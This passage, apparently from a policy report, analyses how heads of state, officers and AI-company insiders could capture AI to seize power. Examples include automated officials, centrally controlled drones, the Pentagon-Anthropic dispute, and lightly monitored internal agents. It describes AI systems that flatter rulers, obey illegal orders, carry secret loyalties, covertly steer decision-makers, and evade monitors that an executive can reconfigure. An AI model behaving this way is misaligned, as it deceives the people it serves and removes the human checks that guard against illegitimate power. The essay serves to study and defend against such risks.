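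A less sensitive system will miss more real opponents, but a more sensitive one will lead the government to harass more people who did not oppose it, which may turn them against it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it. They describe China as swinging between the two errors, most visibly in late 2022, when protests broke out after nearly three years of rigid covid controls and the government suddenly dropped most of them.

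The claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic goes too far. A second check, equally accurate and based on separate evidence, would cut the innocent suspects from 9,999 to about 100 and still leave 98 of the real threats. Cheap AI investigators might make such checks routine, though people who hide from one kind of surveillance often hide from others too.

False alarms are also less of a problem for a ruler who is watching his own officers. If five of his 500 senior officers are plotting, the same system would flag those five and about five others, and a ruthless dictator might be willing to dismiss all ten. Insiders remove far more dictators than crowds do, so this could be where AI is most useful to a ruler. However, the 99% figure is generous, because real coup plots are rare, which leaves few examples for a system to learn from, and plotters have good reason to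 behave normally.

### Flattered by his own machine

Bad information also comes from the ruler's own side. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) warned that AI could undermine dictatorships by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*), contrary to the common view that it would favour them. An official whose career depends on a statistic will falsify it, and an AI that learns from it will confidently repeat the false figure.

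A mistake can also reinforce itself. Suppose a system wrongly marks a province as disloyal. The government sends more police there, they make more arrests, and the arrests go into the data as evidence of disloyalty. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists and courts can challenge the result. Farrell later described the essay's claims as plausible but still in need of evidence, and regarded Yang's work as providing some.

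China's covid health codes showed how local officials can misuse an automated system. The codes on people's phones determined whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The central government had automated the travel checks, but it still relied on the people who could change the codes.

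Propaganda can also reach an AI less directly, through its training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a large public training dataset contained over 3.1 million documents that shared substantial phrasing with Chinese state media (Clark and Kiderra, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*). When the researchers asked commercial chatbots about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments with tighter media control more favourably in the local language than in English.

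A president who asked a chatbot in his own language whether his people were content might get an answer that repeated claims from his own press releases in a more neutral tone, though that study did not look at advice to rulers.

Chatbots can also flatter their users directly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it made the model far too agreeable. CyberPeace, drawing on 2026 research by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes "delusional spiraling", in which a chatbot agrees with a half-formed belief, the user returns more confident, and the chatbot agrees again. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in an artificial reality. His case is extreme and doesn't show how often a chatbot would mislead a head of state.

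This can happen even to a sensible user if he mistakes flattery for evidence. Suppose a president thinks there is a 60% chance that the army will back a self-coup. If he asks an honest adviser who is right 80% of the time, and the adviser says yes, he should raise his estimate to 86%. A flatterer would say yes in any case, so the president should stay at 60% after hearing it. If he takes the flatterer for the honest adviser, he will also go to 86%, and if he asks three times and counts each yes as new evidence, he will reach 99%.

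The overconfident president in an earlier example believed he had a 60% chance of success when he had only 15%. An honest AI would lower his estimate and prevent a bungled attempt, but it could also make him more dangerous by helping him wait until his chances were good. A flattering AI would encourage him to act now, which could make him more reckless and more likely to fail. Mediocre ministers tell a ruler what he wants to hear because they are afraid of him. An AI has no such fear, but a company that wants to keep an important customer may train it to please him, and he may prefer it that way.

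### The decisions he cannot hand over

This evidence suggests that AI can already do much of a ruler's writing and arguing, and much of the work of recognising faces and sorting records. More advanced systems could probably draft decrees, plan logistics and point out forgotten steps. Incompetent governments often fail at these tasks, so good AI could make a weak administrator considerably more dangerous.

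A ruler with AI would still have to decide what he wanted, how much risk to run and whether to believe an answer he disliked. During the Iranian protests of January 2026, the government had AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but millions of people still went into the streets. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the regime survived through extreme violence. An AI could estimate what ordering such violence would lead to, but somebody had to choose to give the order and other people had to carry it out.

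If a ruler's rivals, such as his generals, can use the same AI systems as he does, AI may help them plot as much as it helps him defend himself, and the more competent side may still win. AI makes up for his incompetence most when only he has access to it, and he may need some political skill to secure that exclusive access.

An incompetent ruler would find it hardest to judge whether the AI is loyal. He cannot inspect it himself, and if he asked a second AI, the same company may have built both. He would probably have to rely on an engineer who understood the system well enough to tell whether it served him, and that engineer might also be able to change whom it served. The engineer would be in much the same position as Egorov and Sonin's able vizier.

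## How could heads of state and military officers capture AI?

A head of state who cannot tell whether an AI system serves him can still pressure the people who built it. He can become their biggest customer, regulate them, threaten them and perhaps take over their company. Much of this is legal, so he could get a long way towards capturing AI before anyone had clear grounds to stop him.

### What comes with the office

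An American president commands the armed forces and can send them into American cities under the Insurrection Act. If he declares a national emergency, he can draw on more than a hundred other powers that Congress has granted. A president could cite a real AI emergency, such as a huge cyberattack, to use these powers or request new ones, even though Congress did not write most of the existing laws with AI in mind.

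A head of state also influences what the government buys. Whoever orders a military or administrative AI system can specify whose commands it follows, who may inspect it and who may switch it off. These details attract much less attention than a state of emergency, but they could determine whether an official can block an illegal order ten years later.

The government can compel companies as well as pay them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make firms fill government orders before private ones. It is unclear whether the president could use it to force a company to change how it trains a model. In 1952 President Harry Truman went further and seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave the mills back after about eight weeks. Eight weeks was soon enough for steel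 mills, but someone who seized the world's most capable AI might need much less time to copy it or use it to take control of something else.

These powers do not amount to capture while courts, legislators and the ruler's own staff can still restrain him. AI could weaken those restraints if it replaced officials or soldiers, or if the ruler alone controlled the most advanced systems.

### Automated officials

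Civil servants can obstruct a ruler by refusing an order, telling a journalist or working slowly. Suppose an illegal order to investigate the opposition's donors has to pass through ten officials, each with a 20% chance of refusing or leaking it. The order gets through quietly 11% of the time. If copies of one AI model replace eight of the officials, the copies will probably all respond the same way, so they amount to one check instead of eight. If the model also has a 20% chance of refusing, the order gets through 51% of the time. If the model always obeys, the order gets through 64% of the time.

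These numbers are invented, and real officials influence one another. But the example suggests that a government could lose most of this protection while people still held some of the jobs. A model could also strengthen the protection if it always refused illegal orders, because it would stop this one every time.

AI could replace officials in this way only if it could do long, complicated office work with little supervision, had access to files and payments, and obeyed the ruler even when he broke the law. Forethought imagines a popular president who orders such systems for the whole executive branch, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him proceed. He could then use the systems for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents without any military robots, although he would still need people to make the arrests.

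Much weaker AI might already change the balance. The law professor Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will concentrate power in the presidency. When Goldsmith and Rozenshtein discussed the lecture, Rozenshtein said that he meant the AI of the next three to five years, not superintelligence. (This is Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, and not the Goldsmith who counted self-coups.)

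Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could give a president more power. An abstract from the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists broad new emergency powers to deal with AI crises, nearly perfect automated law enforcement, AI-driven propaganda, and weaker oversight of national security. The fifth, as DiNapoli (2026) explains in a reply, is that a president could finally control the whole executive branch, which the "unitary executive" theory says the constitution puts under his control. The federal government employs about two million civilians, and no president can read all their memos. An AI system could read them all and report every departure from his wishes.

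DiNapoli quotes Rozenshtein's claim that the real limits on presidential power have always been practical, not constitutional. The constitutional limits may be loosening too. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court arguably endorsed a broad version of the unitary executive. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) quotes Jack Goldsmith saying that, on the broadest reading, the president is "completely in control" of a massive administrative apparatus.

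But a president with obedient agencies has not necessarily captured AI. Voters might even find it easier to hold him responsible for what those agencies do. Capture would require him to use the agencies to escape Congress, the courts or the next election, and Rozenshtein's first four mechanisms are more relevant to that than the fifth. The steel case suggests Rozenshtein underrates constitutional limits, since Truman had the practical means to keep the mills and returned them because the court ordered him to.

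The timing is also uncertain. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to reach the federal workforce "sooner or later", under this administration or a future one.

### Armies that obey one person

Yoon's soldiers entered the National Assembly but would not drag the lawmakers out. A leader with a force of machines could avoid such refusals if the machines could recognise people and use force in a crowded building without making a mistake that set off mass protests. Machines would also have to do most of the support work.

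The ruler's orders would also have to override the law and the officers between him and the machines. Ordinary design choices could give them that power. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones. If twenty commanders each hold the codes for 500, a ruler must win over several commanders, who will be watching one another as the two colonels did. If one central system directs all 10,000, he needs to control only that system. Defence planners have legitimate reasons to build such a system, because central control would allow a faster response to a surprise attack.

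A ruler could also gain this control gradually. He might add a presidential override after an accident and remove a second approval because it slowed an exercise. Each change would look like a technical improvement, and officers might not notice that they could no longer refuse until they tried.

### A single national AI project

A ruler could put all advanced AI development under one project to overcome companies' refusal to cooperate and gain exclusive access to the best systems. When several companies have similar models, a president can go to another company if one refuses, but so can Congress, state governments and the president's political opponents.

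A government could have good reasons for such a project, like keeping models away from foreign spies, but the secrecy could also hide it from the people who are supposed to oversee it. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb so secretly that Truman, after almost three months as vice-president, learned what the project was only once he became president. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and letting many parties use the most advanced AI.

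The project would give its head a decisive advantage only if it were far ahead of foreign laboratories and of models that anyone can download. It would also have to do most of its research with AI, because otherwise it would depend on engineers who could resign. A government that nationalised the AI companies too early would get their computers and existing models, but might lose the people who knew how to build the next ones.

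### What officers have and what they lack

A general has troops but no legal authority over an AI company. He can recommend that the army buy a system, but he cannot invoke the Defense Production Act or order engineers to change a model's training. If he made an unusual request, the company could call the ministry.

However, officers may control the computers on which a model runs. Anthropic supplies its AI model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. This helps protect the military from sabotage by the company, but it also means that Anthropic could not switch off a copy controlled by a rebellious officer. The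 copy would keep its original training, including any tendency to refuse him, unless he had people who could retrain it.

He would also have little time, because the ministry could cut off new models, spare parts and electricity, and his copy would fall behind as others improved. He would therefore probably have to turn a brief period of control into political office, as ordinary coup plotters do. If he succeeded, he could use the legal powers of a head of state to capture AI. Most officers would more plausibly capture AI through a coup than use captured AI to stage one.

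Officers also have reason to oppose a ruler who wants machines to answer directly to him, because they would lose their ability to refuse his orders. Former civilian heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But retired officers no longer command anyone, and the case concerned a procurement law, so the brief is weak evidence of what serving generals would do.

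### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute behind that case is the best-documented government attempt to remove an AI company's limits on military use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

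In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to his terms. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The law reserves the "supply chain risk" label for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger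 to national security and the other as essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Eight agencies outside the Pentagon issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called Anthropic hostile, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

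Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under one of the two laws. She rejected the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

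The government did worse in California because it had been careless. It announced its conclusion before assessing the risk, and it admitted to procedural errors. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes Lin's finding that the risk assessment rested on a basic technical misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected. A more competent administration might have avoided these mistakes, but it would still have had to hide the motive that Trump and Hegseth made public.

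In the Washington case, however, a federal appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but held that the law at issue depended on what Anthropic did, not why. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

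Engineers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but under the Washington ruling a company's power to build refusals into its model can count as a security risk. Refusing an illegal order is different from refusing a lawful one, but the government's own lawyers usually decide first which orders are legal. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Much the same is true of any company that builds AI, so the ruling could matter well beyond Anthropic.

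The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree, having reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

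The dispute is good evidence of the government's leverage, which other AI companies will have noticed. A president could shut a leading AI company out of much of the federal government in an afternoon. According to Anthropic's evidence, the full set of measures would have cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Wanting AI without a supplier's conditions is weak evidence that anyone intends to seize power. A president planning a self-coup would want it, but an ordinary defence ministry that dislikes being told how to fight would too. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the ordinary reason, arguing that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier who reserves control over lawful uses. WFMD reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.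 This denial proves little, because someone planning a coup would also make it.

Lin's finding of retaliation is more troubling, because punishing critics is a common part of backsliding. But the administration argued its case in court and complied with Lin's first order for more than five months. A government determined to escape the courts would have been less likely to do either.

### The Super Intelligence Force

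On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the office that manages the federal workforce. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

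The group brings together intelligence, military technology, consumer protection and government employment, which are most of the areas a president would need for the routes described above. But it has no army, no AI models and no new legal powers that anyone has announced. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than conventional regulation. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will examine how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better using its existing authority.

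The group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. A recommendation to take over AI companies or give the president emergency control of data centres would matter far more than the group's existence. The group's name is a poor guide to what it controls, because five days before the announcement Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

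### Party control in China

China's leaders have more direct power over their AI companies than an American president has. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces, which owe their loyalty to the party. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Large private firms have party committees, and state-backed funds hold 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. The ByteDance stake came with a board seat.

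Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, experienced this power after he publicly criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks, they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which was about to raise at least $34 billion. In 2023 he gave up control of the company. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so his criticism may not have been the only reason. But Ma had no realistic prospect of winning in court, because Chinese courts answer to the party. Amodei also angered his government, but he kept his job, continued to criticise it and won one of his two cases.

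Even so, a ruler can control companies without having exclusive access to their AI. Several Chinese firms compete to build the best models, and many publish them for anyone to download, so no one ruler can control who uses them. American export controls have also limited China's supply of advanced chips.

Xi also has little need for a self-coup, since he already controls the courts and the legislature and had the presidential term limit removed in 2018. AI would help him more by reducing his dependence on people. In October 2025 the authorities announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission. Such distrust of his generals gives Xi an obvious reason to want weapons he can control without them. There is no public evidence that he has sought AI that would obey him over the party, though an outsider would be unlikely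 to see such evidence if it existed.

### What stands in a ruler's way

Governments are usually slow to adopt new technology. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, and the military and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. A ruler who wanted loyal AI throughout the government would probably need years, during which people could object or vote him out. Some agencies dropped Claude within hours, but it is easier to switch AI off than to install it.

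Courts work slowly too. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic after a month and gave her main ruling after six months. That was quick for a lawsuit and soon enough to protect a company, but Yoon's attempt was over in a few hours. Judges are better at stopping the preparations for a seizure of power, such as an unlawful contract or the takeover of a company, than at stopping the seizure itself. They also depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI systems that replace those officials might not carry them out.

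In a federal country, a president may also have to overcome state or regional governments. American states run elections and have their own police, and governors command their National Guard troops unless the president takes them into federal service. Controlling every AI system in the federal government would not let a president count Arizona's votes. This division of power protects elections better than it protects people from federal surveillance, and more centralised countries such as France have less of it.

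Rivalry between agencies might also help, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a security risk, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using its new model, Mythos. But by then Lin's order had suspended Trump's ban and senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei, so the agencies had not necessarily defied the president.

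The strongest practical obstacle may be that governments don't build the best AI themselves. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran in late March, a month after Trump said the country did not need Anthropic. Removing a system that other systems depend on takes time. But one company's refusal is a weak obstacle while its competitors are willing to sell. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If all the leading companies refused the same request, a president would have to back down, force them to comply, or find people in government who could build the system without them.

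## How could the leaders and staff of AI companies capture AI?

The people who build the best AI can use it before anyone else, while a president has to buy it or force a company to supply it. They also decide how to train it, and they know things about it that governments don't. To capture a country with it, they would have to use these advantages to gain soldiers, officials or votes, because they don't have any of these now.

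### What the job gives

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's staff could use more capable models than its customers could. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, specifically to models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the best of these models estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, either the staff were overestimating or much of their extra work did little to improve the models.

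Companies can also stop outsiders from using AI to develop advanced AI. When Anthropic released its model Fable in 2026, it built in safeguards to prevent customers from doing this, although its own researchers used Fable and the stronger Mythos to do it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic at first hid these safeguards from users and disclosed them after an outcry. The company said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from catching up. That may well be true, but a company that wanted power for itself would do the same, so the policy is little evidence of Anthropic's motive.

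*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that some insiders may also have versions of a model without the usual safety filters. An employee using one of these versions might get a plan for a coup, which the public version should refuse to give. Companies publish very little about who has access to unfiltered versions.

Access to computing power is unequal even inside a company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits", and that people working on anything other than language models were often refused or given too little. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this, saying that long-term research still got most of the company's computing power. Either way, executives choose which experiments happen, so an executive could approve his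 own illicit project, while an engineer would have to hide one from the executives.

Outsiders depend on the companies for most of what they know. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that Anthropic had given it "unprecedented access to internal data", but the company redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Outsiders do get some access to other companies, and earlier in the year METR had also tested the strongest internal models at Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR was invited to do this work, and a company with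 something to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

### Fewer people who could object

Training a leading AI model has so far taken hundreds of people, any of whom could refuse an order, resign or call a journalist. If AI did their work, a chief executive who wanted to capture AI would have far fewer people to convince. Even an executive with no such plan might replace staff, because AI is cheaper and people slow it down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input.

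The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A leader could choose those 100 people for their loyalty and leave the difficult work to AI, so he would largely avoid the dictator's choice between able and loyal subordinates.

AI systems that replace staff might also refuse fewer unethical orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI to replace its senior engineers and tells it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. The AI will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused, including some that make a later coup possible.

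In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. People therefore still controlled the research, and Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff at the leading companies still made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. If automation moves from junior to senior roles, these staff will be among the last to be replaced.

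People already supervise AI only lightly in some places. About 30,000 AI agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time that August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the monitors' flagging rate that the agents produced 50 to 100 million records a week, so people read at most one in a million.

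Pistillo and colleagues worry that AI with harmful goals of its own could go undetected. They do not discuss capture by people, but a person using the agents for a private purpose would benefit from the same gap. The monitors might catch him, and a suspicious case should be among the 50 that reach a human. So it matters a great deal who can change what the monitors look for. An ordinary engineer probably couldn't change it unnoticed, but a chief executive might order the change.

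Formal approval by colleagues may not be much of an obstacle either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. If a leader's AI prepared the papers for a safety committee, it might steer the committee towards the decision the leader wanted, so the leader would not need to overrule it.

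### Chief executives and engineers

Researchers who study this fear company leaders much more than ordinary staff. Forethought considers leaders the people most likely to create secretly loyal AI, especially once they have replaced their employees. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is also most concerned about company leaders, along with states. He groups senior technical staff with executives because they too can access the training systems, use unfiltered models and get around monitoring, and because automation will replace them late.

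An ordinary engineer has real but limited access. *AI Integrity* describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise, and liable to prosecution if caught. The engineer must also work around colleagues who have no reason to cover for him, whereas the chief executive can promote, move or dismiss those colleagues.

Two incidents with xAI's Grok in 2025 show that an engineer can change how an AI behaves, but only to a limited extent. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said an employee had added this without approval, and the company removed it. In May, another change made Grok bring up "white genocide". The company said somebody had got around its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and stop employees from changing them without review.

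If these accounts are right, on two occasions a single employee was able to change the political answers of a system with millions of users. But outsiders could not check the accounts, and in May xAI did not name the person responsible. Both changes were to written instructions, which are much easier to inspect than what a model has learned in training. In February, users discovered the problem by getting Grok to reveal its instructions. An engineer who wanted lasting influence would need to make a change that was far harder to find.

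The kind of review process xAI promised should stop a rogue engineer, but it would do less to stop the company's owner, because a change he ordered would be authorised.

### When staff use their leverage

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company and had the legal right to dismiss him, but it had not first secured the support of the staff or of Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

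Like Castillo in Peru, the directors announced their decision before they knew whether the people they depended on would accept it. They had formal authority, but they could not run an AI company without researchers. The employees had real control because nobody could replace them quickly. They used it to protect their leader, so it is doubtful that they would act as a check on him. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

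Automation takes power from employees, and who gains it depends on how the company has set up its systems. If AI had been doing most of the research, the employees' threat to leave would have mattered much less. Altman might have stayed dismissed if the AI and the computer systems followed the board's orders, but if they followed his, he could have locked the directors out without anyone's support.

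Employees have had less success when they opposed their leaders. According to The Hill, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in a 2024 letter that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable to the public". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on the military use of AI. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter's role was very close to that of the radio station in Singh's theory of coups, which is to create common knowledge. But it didn't stop OpenAI from making its own deal with the Pentagon,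 or Google from later signing one that surprised and enraged some of its staff, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports. Employees have much less leverage when it is common knowledge only that they disapprove, and not that they will walk out.

Some company leaders backed the largest of these letters, so it was not a revolt against them. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day later. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape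 the wording.

The letter suggests that leaders feel constrained by one another. Because so many of them signed it, it is no evidence that staff could stop a leader who wanted too much power. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. By November there was more open disagreement. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, relaying a later Axios investigation, describes researchers and executives as divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models, with some researchers calling for a pause.

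An employee who loses such an argument can leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which got a lot of attention. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, later helped write METR's assessment of Anthropic, which let him examine an AI company from outside. But each departure removes someone who might have objected to the next decision, and a leader who wanted compliant staff might welcome that.

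### Would a secret loyalty stay secret?

Banerjee thinks that secret loyalties will become a serious risk within a few years, once AI can do AI research by itself and pass a loyalty on to its successors. He nevertheless argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. Somebody has to create a secret loyalty, and Banerjee finds five advantages for defenders in that fact:

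| What helps the defenders | Why |
|---|---|
| The attack may be repeatable | Defenders could carry it out on a test model and learn what traces it leaves |
| A person has to ask for it | He will probably give the job to an AI researcher, so defenders can watch what people ask AI to do |
| Rival companies' models are unlikely to share it | They can check one another's work |
| Catching the culprit removes him | The company can dismiss him, and he may go to prison, whereas misalignment can recur in the next model |
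| There are few plausible beneficiaries | Defenders can test a model for loyalty to each of them |

Banerjee counts about 25 people who deserve close attention, mainly company leaders and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training. Even the larger group is small enough to check one by one, whereas nobody can list all the goals a misaligned model might have.

Banerjee calls the first advantage a weak claim, because a method of attack might not come with a way to detect it. He also doubts that the companies have the necessary monitoring and security. He thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, and its rivals' models might then be too weak to check its work.

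The advantages also shrink as the culprit becomes more senior. Monitoring what people ask AI to do works well against an engineer, because his managers can read the logs. Banerjee himself says that senior executives can get around monitoring, so a chief executive might exempt his own conversations. A researcher is easy to remove, but when OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive, for reasons other than capturing AI, they lost their own seats. Comparing the company's models with rival models remains the most effective check, because a chief executive does not control his competitors, but it requires somebody outside the company, such as a defence ministry, to buy from several suppliers and test their models against each other.

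Banerjee's case is convincing for ordinary staff but much less so for the leaders he fears most. Defenders who answered to the board or a regulator, and whom the chief executive could not dismiss, would restore some of the lost protection. A modest chance of discovery might also deter a leader, because he has a fortune and a company to lose. Similarly, in the theory of coups, a plotter with more to lose waits for better odds.

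### What a company lacks

An AI company has no police or army. If its chief executive defies a court order to hand over a model, officers can arrest him, and his models cannot stop them without controlling weapons or the officers' own systems. To overcome this, he would need to build robots, sell the army AI that is loyal to him, hack other people's weapons or find an ally in the state. The first two would probably take years, during which the government might notice. Hacking could be quicker, but only if his AI were much better than the army's defences.

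The leader of an AI company also depends on other companies. Most AI developers rent at least some of their computers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's supply. The most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan. Stopping a company's supply of new chips would restrain it slowly, because it could keep using its old ones for years. Cutting off the electricity would work immediately, but only if the authorities knew where all the copies of the model were running.

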